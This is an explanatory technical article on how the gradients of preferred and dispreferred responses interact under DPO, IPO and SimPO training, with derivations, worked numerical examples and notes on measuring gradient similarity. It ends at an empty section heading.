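# How the gradients of preferred and dispreferred responses interact in preference optimisation

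## Preference pairs, losses and gradients

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater preferred, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. Developers use these methods late in training, once the model writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are closely related.

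The two responses in a pair often resemble each other, and the model produces both with the same parameters. An update that lowers the probability of one therefore tends to change the probability of the other too. The size of this effect depends on how closely the gradients of the two responses align and on the norms of those gradients.

### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the part of the response that exists so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities:

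π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π_θ is the model and θ is its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the log-probability of the response is −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. A log-probability is never above zero, and adding a token can never raise it. An ordinary response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −200 or −300. The sum includes only the response's tokens; the pseudocode for a DPO step in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) masks out the prompt's tokens.

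Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before training on preference comparisons. They collect examples of good responses, but none of responses to avoid, and train the model to raise the log-probability of each one. The loss, which is the number that training minimises, is therefore the negative log-probability of the response.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model generates both responses and a person labels them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the pairs can also come from an existing dataset, and that the rater can be another AI system. The preferred response is called the chosen response, y_w (w for "winner"), and the dispreferred one is called the rejected response, y_l (l for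 "loser"). The label only ranks the two responses against each other, so both may be good or both may be bad.

### Three losses built on a margin

The older way to learn from such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high scores while keeping it close to its starting point. The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

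DPO does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the reinforcement-learning problem: the best model takes the probability that a reference model π_ref gives to a response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and divides by a factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

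Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains of the difference is β times a quantity that anyone can compute from four log-probabilities, the margin:

m = ( log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) ) − ( log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) )

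The DPO loss for one pair is then

L_DPO = −log σ(βm).

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Training starts from the same copy, so the margin starts at zero and measures how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed since. The constant β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model in the original reinforcement-learning problem. In the loss, it multiplies the margin, so a larger β means that a smaller margin is enough to bring the loss close to zero. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.31. With β = 1, the same margin gives a loss of less than 0.0001, and the pair contributes almost no gradient.

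The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can lead to overfitting. Suppose raters always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in score, and the optimal DPO model gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Real datasets are prone to this problem because most pairs have only one label, so a response that 80% of raters would prefer can appear to win every time.

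Their remedy, IPO, gives the margin a target:

L_IPO = ( m − 1/(2τ) )²

The constant τ plays the same role as β in DPO. A larger τ makes the target smaller and keeps the model closer to the reference. If the reference model gives each of two possible responses a probability of one half, and raters always prefer the first, DPO moves the first response's probability to 1, while IPO stops at 0.62 if τ = 1 and at 0.99 if τ = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three or four possible actions, not on language models, so their experiments support the algebra more than any claim about practice.

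Because the IPO target is measured from the reference model, a model can reach it and still rank the pair incorrectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) works out when this happens. For example, if the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 lower than the rejected one, and the IPO target is 5, then a model with zero IPO loss still puts the chosen response 15 lower.

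SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

SimPO divides each response's summed log-probability by its length because longer responses have lower sums simply by being longer. Without this normalisation, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the chosen response is the longer one. The constant γ is a target margin that the difference between the two averages, scaled by β, should exceed. The IPO loss rises again once the margin overshoots its target, whereas the SimPO loss keeps falling past γ, but more slowly. Meng and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well.

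On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against a baseline, the base Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons after a correction for length. Setting γ to zero reduced this to 16.8%, and removing length normalisation instead reduced it to 11.9%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defined IPO on summed log-probabilities, but the widely used TRL library averages them over tokens, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues note in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). A plot of "log-probability under IPO" may therefore show either the sum or the average.

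The three losses depend on the two responses only through the difference between their log-probabilities, which SimPO averages per token. Subtracting 50 from both log-probabilities leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged, and subtracting 50 from both per-token averages leaves the SimPO loss unchanged. Yuan and colleagues write these losses and several others in one general form and call the family margin-based. Some losses in the family add a separate term that constrains the chosen response's log-probability, but the standard forms of DPO, IPO and SimPO do not.

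### The gradient of the DPO loss

A model with a billion parameters is a point in a space with a billion dimensions, and training moves the point. The gradient of a quantity is a vector with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the quantity changes when that parameter alone increases. The vector points in the direction that raises the quantity fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

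The chosen gradient g_w is the gradient of log π_θ(y_w | x), and the rejected gradient g_l is the gradient of log π_θ(y_l | x). SFT on the chosen response steps along g_w alone.

The DPO gradient follows in two steps. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out when one differentiates the margin, whose gradient is g_w − g_l. The derivative of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two:

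∇L_DPO = −βσ(−βm) (g_w − g_l)

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, so each update is a small positive step size times βσ(−βm)(g_w − g_l). The loss only scales the gradients of the two responses, and in DPO it scales both by the same factor. IPO and SimPO use the same two gradients with different multipliers, the loss weights d_w and d_l.

The factor σ(−βm) depends on how far training has already separated the pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) describes how it starts at 1/2, when the margin is zero, and falls continuously as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it is 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50. At a margin of −10, where the model has moved the wrong way, it is 0.73. The factor changes this way because the loss is steep while the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded preference a low probability and flattens out as that probability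 approaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Across a dataset, the shrinking weight concentrates most of the training on a minority of pairs that the model is slow to learn. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the weight that each of 1,000 pairs received while they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12% of the total weight, close to an even share. After three passes, the top tenth accounted for 52%.

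### Comparing two gradients

Three measurements describe how g_w and g_l relate. To illustrate them in two dimensions, let g_w = (4, 3) and g_l = (0, 5).

The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both gradients here have norm 5, so the norm ratio R, the norm of the rejected gradient divided by the norm of the chosen one, is 1.

The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which here gives 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It is useful in training because a small step in the parameters changes a quantity by approximately the inner product of the step and that quantity's gradient. This first-order approximation ignores curvature and gets worse as the step gets bigger.

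Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the gradient similarity ρ, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which here is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones and does not depend on the gradients' lengths. Doubling the rejected gradient to (0, 10), for example, doubles the inner product to 30 and the norm ratio to 2 but leaves ρ at 0.6. Two pairs with the same similarity can therefore behave quite differently in training.

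### How a margin can grow

Suppose both responses in a pair start at a log-probability of −100. Training could take the chosen one to −90 and the rejected one to −110, as most people would expect. It could also take them to −120 and −140, or to −70 and −90. The margin grows by 20 in every case, so the DPO loss is the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these three pathways in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. They regard the first, where the rejected response's log-probability falls and the chosen one's does not, as the natural goal after SFT, though not always the best outcome.

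In practice, both log-probabilities often fall. A drop from −100 to −120 makes a response almost 500 million times less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both falling in Pythia-410M, a small model, while DPO continues to widen the gap between them. Yuan and colleagues saw the same decline under DPO in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on a summarisation dataset. They also show a run on that dataset in which both log-probabilities rose.

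Razin and colleagues named the downward case likelihood displacement: a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the preference loss improves.

How much this matters depends on where the pairs came from. If the model wrote both responses itself, it is not obvious that training should make the better one more likely. Yuan and colleagues worry about two other situations. One is a fall in the probability of a chosen response that is a correct proof or a stronger model's answer. The other is a rise in the probability of an unsafe rejected response, which is a failure however wide the margin.

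The DPO gradient has two terms, which Rafailov and colleagues labelled "increase likelihood of y_w" and "decrease likelihood of y_l". Each label is correct for a small step along that term alone. But DPO applies both terms at once to the same parameters, and the step against g_l also changes the likelihood of the chosen response unless the inner product of the two responses' gradients is zero.

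## How one update moves both responses

To first order, the two gradients' norms and inner product determine the net effect of a DPO update on both responses.

### The change in each log-probability

One step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the parameters by

Δθ = C (g_w − g_l), with C = ηβσ(−βm).

Here η is the step size, and C is always positive. To first order, the change in the chosen log-probability is the inner product of this step with g_w:

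Δ log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ g_w · C(g_w − g_l) = C ( |g_w|² − g_w · g_l ),

where the dot stands for the inner product, and the inner product of g_w with itself is its squared norm, |g_w|². For the rejected response, the same calculation gives

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ g_l · C(g_w − g_l) = C ( g_w · g_l − |g_l|² ).

Yuan and colleagues derived this pair of equations and named the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same result for probabilities rather than log-probabilities. The only difference is an extra factor of π_θ(y_w | x) in the change to the chosen response's probability, which is positive and so does not affect the direction of the change.

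In the earlier two-dimensional example, g_w = (4, 3) and g_l = (0, 5), so both squared norms are 25 and the inner product is 15. A step along g_w alone, as in SFT, would raise the chosen log-probability by 25C, but it would also raise the rejected one by 15C. A step against g_l alone would lower the rejected log-probability by 25C and the chosen one by 15C. DPO takes both steps at once, so the chosen log-probability rises by 10C and the rejected one falls by 10C. Chen and colleagues call the chosen response's gain from its own gradient "self-reinforcement" and its loss from the rejected response's gradient "coupling drag".

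According to Chen and colleagues, the inner product is typically positive in fine-tuning because of the tokens the responses share and how the model represents them.

### Three possible outcomes

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin:

Δm ≈ C ( |g_w|² − 2 g_w · g_l + |g_l|² ) = C |g_w − g_l|²

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step never shrinks the margin, and it leaves the margin unchanged only if the two gradients are identical. This rules out the worst outcome, in which the chosen response falls while the rejected one rises. Three outcomes remain, and the inner product decides between them:

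| Inner product g_w · g_l | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than \|g_w\|² but smaller than \|g_l\|² | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than \|g_l\|² but smaller than \|g_w\|² | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product can never exceed both squared norms, because it is at most |g_w| × |g_l|, which lies between them.

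It helps to separate direction from length. The inner product equals ρ|g_w||g_l|, so the condition for the chosen response not to fall, g_w · g_l ≤ |g_w|², becomes ρ ≤ |g_w|/|g_l|. The condition for the rejected response not to rise becomes ρ ≤ |g_l|/|g_w| in the same way. With R = |g_l|/|g_w|, these are

- chosen response does not fall: ρ ≤ 1/R
- rejected response does not rise: ρ ≤ R

Since ρ is at most 1, at least one condition always holds. The response with the longer gradient is certain to move in the intended direction, so the rejected log-probability falls when R > 1 and the chosen log-probability rises when R < 1. The other log-probability may rise or fall. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice, which fits how often both log-probabilities fall under DPO.

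The outcome therefore depends on the gradients' relative lengths as well as their cosine similarity. If the two gradients have the same length, both conditions hold at any similarity, and even at ρ = 0.99 the chosen response becomes slightly more likely and the rejected one slightly less likely. If the rejected gradient is ten times as long as the chosen one, a similarity of 0.2 is enough to make the chosen response less likely.

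A high cosine leaves less room for the gradients to differ in length. For positive ρ, the intended outcome requires R to lie between ρ and 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the range is 0.5 to 2, and at ρ = 0.9 it is only 0.9 to 1.11. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding range for any loss of this kind the disentanglement band. The DPO version is simple because DPO gives both gradients the same weight.

A negative cosine always gives the intended result, because R and 1/R are both positive and both conditions therefore hold whatever the lengths. The drag also changes sign, so pushing the rejected response down helps to raise the chosen one.

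### A worked example

Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 3 and the rejected gradient has norm 5, so R is 1.67 and 1/R is 0.6. At ρ = 0.8, the inner product is 0.8 × 3 × 5 = 12. In units of C, the chosen response changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and the rejected response by 12 − 25 = −13. Both fall, and the margin between them grows by 10.

At ρ = 0.4 the inner product is only 6. The chosen response now gains 3, the rejected one loses 19, and the margin grows by 22. The crossover is at ρ = 0.6, where the chosen response doesn't move.

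Swapping the gradient lengths at ρ = 0.8 leaves the inner product at 12, but both responses now rise instead of falling. The chosen response gains 25 − 12 = 13 and the rejected one gains 12 − 9 = 3. The table also includes a pair with equal lengths and one with a negative cosine.

| \|g_w\| | \|g_l\| | ρ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | −3 | −13 | +10 |
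| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | +13 | +3 | +10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 | +3 | −19 | +22 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.2 | +12 | −28 | +40 |

The first three pairs have the same cosine and the same growth in margin, but in one both responses become less likely, in another the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and in the third both become more likely. Monitoring the margin and the cosine is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases.

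The constant C multiplies every change in the table, so it affects the size of each change but not its sign. In this approximation, a smaller step size or a different β cannot turn a step that lowers the probability of both responses into one that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's. The signs depend on the gradients and, in losses that weight the two gradients unequally, on the ratio of the weights.

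### Large steps

The first-order change grows in proportion to the step size, while the error from ignoring curvature grows roughly with the square of the step size. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat this error as negligible because step sizes are usually around 0.00001.

That is reasonable for the margin of most pairs, but less safe for the chosen response. The chosen response's change is the difference between two quantities that can be large and nearly equal, such as 9 and 12 in the worked example. Near the crossover this difference is close to zero, so a small error can reverse its sign.

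Yuan and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. The chosen and rejected responses differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". In two of their datasets, the measured gradients satisfied both conditions, so the chosen log-probability should have risen, but it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, but they did not isolate that cause, and an adaptive optimiser or interference between pairs could produce the same mismatch. A measured ρ below 1/R therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen log-probability will rise over a training run, though the result doesn't undermine the claim that the two responses are coupled.

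Extrapolating from one set of gradients over a whole run is riskier still, because the gradients change as the parameters move. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. A task passed if a first-order model built before training achieved at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. Some tasks passed consistently, but sorting questions by type failed in every run. These tasks were small and did not involve preference training, and predicting a whole run is much harder than predicting one step. Chen and colleagues therefore use the equations to find the direction of movement at a given moment, not to predict exact trajectories.

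### Adam's rescaled steps

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each parameter. Adam divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *LESS* that, to first order, the change in a quantity is then the inner product of its gradient with Adam's rescaled step, rather than with the raw gradient of the training loss.

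For DPO, this means the expressions in |g_w|², |g_l|² and g_w · g_l no longer hold. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves approximately like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* derives the first-order change for this case and reports that fine-tuning with sign descent performed comparably to Adam.

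The choice of optimiser can determine whether the chosen response rises or falls. Let g_w = (2, −3) and g_l = (−2, −4). The squared norms are 13 and 20 and the inner product is 8, so plain gradient descent raises the chosen response by 5 and lowers the rejected one by 12, in units of C. Sign descent replaces the difference g_w − g_l = (4, 1) with (1, 1). The chosen response then changes by 2 − 3 = −1 and the rejected one by −2 − 4 = −6, in units of the step size. Both fall, even though ρ (0.50) is below 1/R (0.81). Plain gradient descent moves the first parameter four times as far as the second, because the two gradients differ most there, while sign descent moves both parameters equally.

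The margin still grows in this example, and sign descent on a single pair can never shrink it. Full Adam can, because its running averages include gradients from earlier batches, which may point in a direction that reduces the current pair's margin. The cosine and norm ratio of the raw gradients still indicate how strongly two responses are coupled, but 1/R is no longer the exact threshold under Adam.

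### Other pairs in the batch

A real update combines the gradients of many pairs. If the pairs in a batch carry the numbers j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chosen response of pair i changes by approximately

Δ log π_θ(y_w⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≈ Σ_j C_j ( g_w⁽ⁱ⁾ · g_w⁽ʲ⁾ − g_w⁽ⁱ⁾ · g_l⁽ʲ⁾ ).

The term with j = i is the single-pair result, and every other term is interference from another pair. Interference raises the response's probability when its gradient resembles those of other pairs' chosen responses, and lowers it when its gradient resembles those of their rejected responses. A batch of 64 pairs has 63 interference terms. If a pair's own term is +3 and the others average −0.1, the total is −3.3, and the chosen response becomes less likely even though its own pair satisfies both conditions.

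Xia and colleagues found that influence between examples is strong enough to guide data selection. They ranked instruction-tuning examples by how closely each one's Adam step aligned with the gradients of a target task, and training on the top 5% often beat training on the full dataset.

Kim and colleagues looked for interference directly in DPO. They took 64 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response written by ChatGPT-4o, and added two more responses per prompt. One was an independent answer that differed in meaning and style from the chosen and rejected responses. The other was a light edit of the chosen response, with synonyms, paraphrases or altered punctuation. They then compared two kinds of update, both using plain gradient descent. In the first, they took one step on a single pair, recorded how the four responses to its prompt had moved, and restored the original parameters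 before the next pair. In the second, they took one step on all 64 pairs together.

When each pair was used alone, the update had the intended effect. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the independent one barely changed. The edited copy of the chosen response also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. When all 64 pairs contributed to the same step, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "semantic spillover", in which the gradient from one pair changes the likelihood of responses with related meanings in other pairs.

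The comparison uses a single plain gradient step, which excludes the effects of Adam and of gradients drifting over training. But the joint update sums the 64 gradients instead of averaging them, so at the same step size it moves the parameters much further than a single-pair update does, and some of the reversal could come from curvature. Repeating the joint step with the step size divided by 64 would separate the effect of curvature from the effect of combining the gradients.

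Their theory also leaves out how the two responses in a pair affect each other. It predicts that a step on one pair always raises the chosen response's probability, because the proof keeps only each response's own squared gradient and drops the inner product between the two gradients. Small steps do not justify dropping this term, since it is proportional to the step size, just like the one they keep. The single-pair results agree with their prediction, but they are equally consistent with the equations of Yuan and colleagues if those pairs had ρ below 1/R. A fall in the chosen response's probability can therefore come from its own pair or from other pairs in the batch, and measuring g_w and g_l for one pair detects only the first.

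## How the similarity is measured

Measuring the gradient similarity of one pair takes two backward passes. A backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients in training, starts from one number the model produced and works back through the layers to find how that number changes with each parameter. The first pass starts from the log-probability of the chosen response, summed over its tokens, and produces g_w. The second does the same for the rejected response and produces g_l. These two vectors are enough to compute the inner product, both norms, the cosine and the norm ratio.

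The similarity between g_w and g_l can't be recovered from the gradient that a normal DPO run computes. The backward pass starts from the loss, so it returns a multiple of g_w − g_l, and many different pairs of gradients have the same difference.

Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, has to be off, because otherwise even two identical responses would have different gradients. The norm ratio R also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities over tokens. Averaging divides each gradient by the length of its response, which changes R but not the cosine. If a 100-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected response have summed gradients of equal norm, R is 1 with sums and 0.33 with averages.

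The cosine should be reported with the gradient norms, because the probability of the chosen response falls under DPO when ρ exceeds 1/R. The inner product alone can also mislead. If both gradients become ten times shorter while the angle between them stays the same, the inner product falls by a factor of 100, which could look on a plot as if the two responses had become unrelated.

Gradients shorten as a model becomes more confident. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) derive this for the first stage of the backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the raw scores the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. The absolute values of this gradient's entries add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token in the response. The sum is 1.8 when p is 0.1 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. Logging the inner product and both norms at each measurement is enough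 to separate a change in angle from a change in length.

### Token pairs and layers

A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients, and the inner product splits into one term for every combination of a chosen token and a rejected token:

g_w · g_l = Σ_i Σ_j g_w,i · g_l,j

Here g_w,i is the gradient of the i-th chosen token's log-probability, and g_l,j is that of the j-th rejected token's. Responses of 200 and 300 tokens give a grid of 60,000 terms. Yuan and colleagues plot such a grid for one pair of short sentences as a heat map of cosines, with both strongly positive and negative entries.

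A grid of cosines is easy to misread because it gives every token the same visual weight. The gradients of two tokens that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 may have a cosine close to 1 but add almost nothing to the inner product, because both gradients are tiny. The inner product also includes pairs of tokens at different positions. For two 200-token responses, matching positions account for only 200 of the 40,000 terms. The other terms can matter. In Yuan and colleagues' algebra for responses that differ only in their last token, the terms that link the last token to the earlier ones determine whether the two log-probabilities move together.

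The similarity can be split by layer in a similar way. The total inner product and squared norms are sums of the values for each layer, but the cosine is not, and layers with large gradients dominate it. Suppose that in a lower layer both gradients have norm 1 and a cosine of −0.9, while in an upper layer both have norm 10 and a cosine of 0.5. The cosine over both layers is 0.49, which barely reflects the near-opposition in the lower layer.

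*Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (ICML 2026) analyses the gradients of DPO and reports that pairs with semantically complex prompts mainly drive updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which response is better affects updates in the upper layers. A training schedule based on this finding, which sets separate paces for prompt complexity and preference uncertainty, beat ordinary DPO by 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

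This finding and the usual picture of language models, in which lower layers hold syntax and upper layers hold meaning, can both be true. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) cites probing studies for that picture, which test what information a layer's activations contain. The layers where a model holds information can differ from those where training would change the parameters most, which is what gradients show. Neither result gives the angle between g_w and g_l in each layer, and a layer can receive large updates from pairs with aligned or opposed gradients. Still, the finding about updates is a reason for caution with any measurement that uses only the top layer.

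### Averaging over a batch

Training code handles pairs in batches, so the easiest thing to log is one number per batch. Averaging the pairs' cosines and taking the cosine of the averaged gradients can both hide opposed pairs. Suppose a batch contains two pairs. In one, g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (−1, 0), so the cosine is −1. In the other, both gradients are (0, 3), so the cosine is 1. The average of the cosines is 0, which matches neither pair's cosine. The averaged gradients are (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and their cosine is 0.8, which makes the batch look strongly aligned.

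Averaging the gradients first tends to raise the cosine in realistic batches too. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a component that all responses share, such as a general push towards fluent English, and a larger component of its own in an unrelated direction. If the shared component has a squared norm of 1 and the individual component a squared norm of 9, the cosine for each pair is 0.1. Averaging over 32 pairs leaves the shared component intact but divides the squared norm of the individual component by 32, which raises the cosine between the averaged gradients to 0.78.

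The PyTorch code that Chen and colleagues publish for estimating gradient norms averages the log-probabilities over the batch before differentiating, so it has this problem whenever the batch holds more than one pair. Using one pair per batch avoids the problem but makes the estimates very noisy. Chen and colleagues deal with the noise by keeping a running average of the logarithms of the norms, which stops a few very long gradients from dominating. That is sensible for steering a training run, but to find out how pairs differ, it is better to save each pair's values and plot their distribution.

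### Cheaper estimates

One gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at two bytes per number. The simplest way to save memory is to measure the gradient for only part of the model. Chen and colleagues use the output layer, which turns the model's final internal representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. When they train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters, they use the last adapter layers instead.

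This shortcut was checked on Mistral-7B by computing the disentanglement band twice, once from the output side only and once from all trainable parameters. The two bands had similar widths and followed the same trend, both under DPO and under one other loss. Because the band's width depends only on ρ, this is fairly direct evidence that the shortcut preserves the cosine. The model was trained with adapters, so "all trainable parameters" presumably means all the adapter weights, not all seven billion weights in the model.

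The shortcut adds little to training time. Chen and colleagues use the measurements to adjust the loss. With this adjustment, a run on Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. For Pythia-410M, where they trained every parameter, the average run took 59 minutes instead of 50.

Dutulescu and colleagues measure gradients through adapters attached to every linear layer of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, after its supervised fine-tuning. They never train the adapters, and they remove nothing from the later DPO run, which updates the whole model. An ordinary LoRA adapter would make a poor probe because one of its two matrices starts at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero as well. They therefore use PiSSA, a LoRA variant that splits each weight matrix into components ranked by size, moves the largest into the adapter and freezes the rest. This leaves the model's output unchanged and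 gives both adapter matrices useful gradients from the start. At rank 64, meaning 64 components per matrix, the probe has about 160 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model.

The probe does not measure any part of the gradients outside those components. If the full gradients were (2, 3) and (2, −3) and the probe covered only the first entry, it would give a cosine of 1, while the true value is −0.38. Dutulescu and colleagues defend the choice with earlier experiments in which the loss and the gradient norm under PiSSA training closely followed those of full fine-tuning. Those results support using the probe to measure the length of gradients more than the angle between them. Dutulescu and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of probe and full-parameter alignment to future work.

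Scoring individual tokens is harder because each needs its own gradient. For a 500-token response, even the small probe would produce 80 billion numbers. Dutulescu and colleagues avoid storing them by using forward-mode differentiation, which calculates how fast every output changes along one fixed direction in parameter space, rather than how one output changes with every parameter. If the direction is the chosen gradient, the rate of change of each rejected token's log-probability equals the inner product of that token's gradient with the chosen gradient. One pass gives the scores for all 500 tokens, and only those 500 numbers need storing.

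The method gives inner products but not the norms of the token gradients, so it cannot produce cosines. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore use inner products, which they rescale within each response. Before comparing anything with the chosen gradient, they divide each chosen token's contribution to it by 2(1 − p), so that a few surprising tokens do not determine its direction. The altered gradient better reflects what the response as a whole supports, but the scores no longer sum to the g_w · g_l that determines a DPO step.

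Random projection addresses a different problem, comparing gradients across a whole dataset. Dutulescu and colleagues would need about 134 terabytes to store one probe gradient for each of the roughly 209,000 pairs in their data, at four bytes per number. They instead compress each chosen gradient to 1,000 numbers with CountSketch, which randomly assigns each entry a sign and one of 1,000 bins, then sums the entries in each bin. This preserves inner products on average, with a typical error in the cosine of about 0.03 to 0.04. That is accurate enough to distinguish a cosine of 0.5 from 0.1, but not 0.02 from zero. They use the compressed gradients only to cluster the pairs, then compute the scores from the uncompressed probe gradients.

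Scoring all 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with about 40 for one full training run. This more than doubles the compute needed for a single run, but developers who train many times on the same data need to compute the scores only once. Someone who only wants to know what a dataset looks like can score a sample instead. At about one GPU-second per pair, 1,000 pairs would take under 20 minutes on one GPU.

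### Values on real preference data

Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses while training Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through the data. It was usually positive and below 1, but it varied with the loss. It was small under CPO, which adds a term to the margin loss that directly rewards a higher log-probability of the preferred response.

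The main dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four completions that GPT-4 scored. The best completion becomes the chosen response, and one drawn at random from the other three becomes the rejected response. Because the two are separate answers rather than edited copies of each other, near-identical wording is unlikely to be the main reason their gradients have positive similarity.

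Yuan and colleagues plotted the cosine for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B under a range of losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They started from the publicly released instruction-tuned models, did no further supervised fine-tuning, and trained rank-64 LoRA adapters for one epoch. Both log-probabilities fell under DPO in these runs. This is consistent with a positive cosine but does not establish one, because Adam and interference from other pairs could also have contributed.

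Both groups present the cosine as curves over training, which show little about how much it varies between pairs at a given point in training. Most measurements on larger models come from runs that trained adapters, and the cosine over adapter weights may differ from the cosine over the full model. The safest conclusion is that positive similarity is common on ordinary preference data. Specific figures, such as 0.3 or 0.6, can be compared only if the model, dataset, loss and set of parameters are stated for each.

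Dutulescu and colleagues score the alignment of each rejected token before DPO starts. They divide each token's score by the largest absolute score in its response, then convert the result into a weight, with 0.5 meaning no alignment. The mean weight was 0.489, which corresponds to an average score of only about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. So a typical rejected token is close to neutral, and a minority of tokens account for most of the alignment or opposition. The slight positive average may be too high, because each score is the larger of the token's alignment with its own chosen response and its alignment with the dataset's average chosen gradient. The alignment with the dataset average was larger for 21% of tokens.

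### What text and embeddings can stand in for

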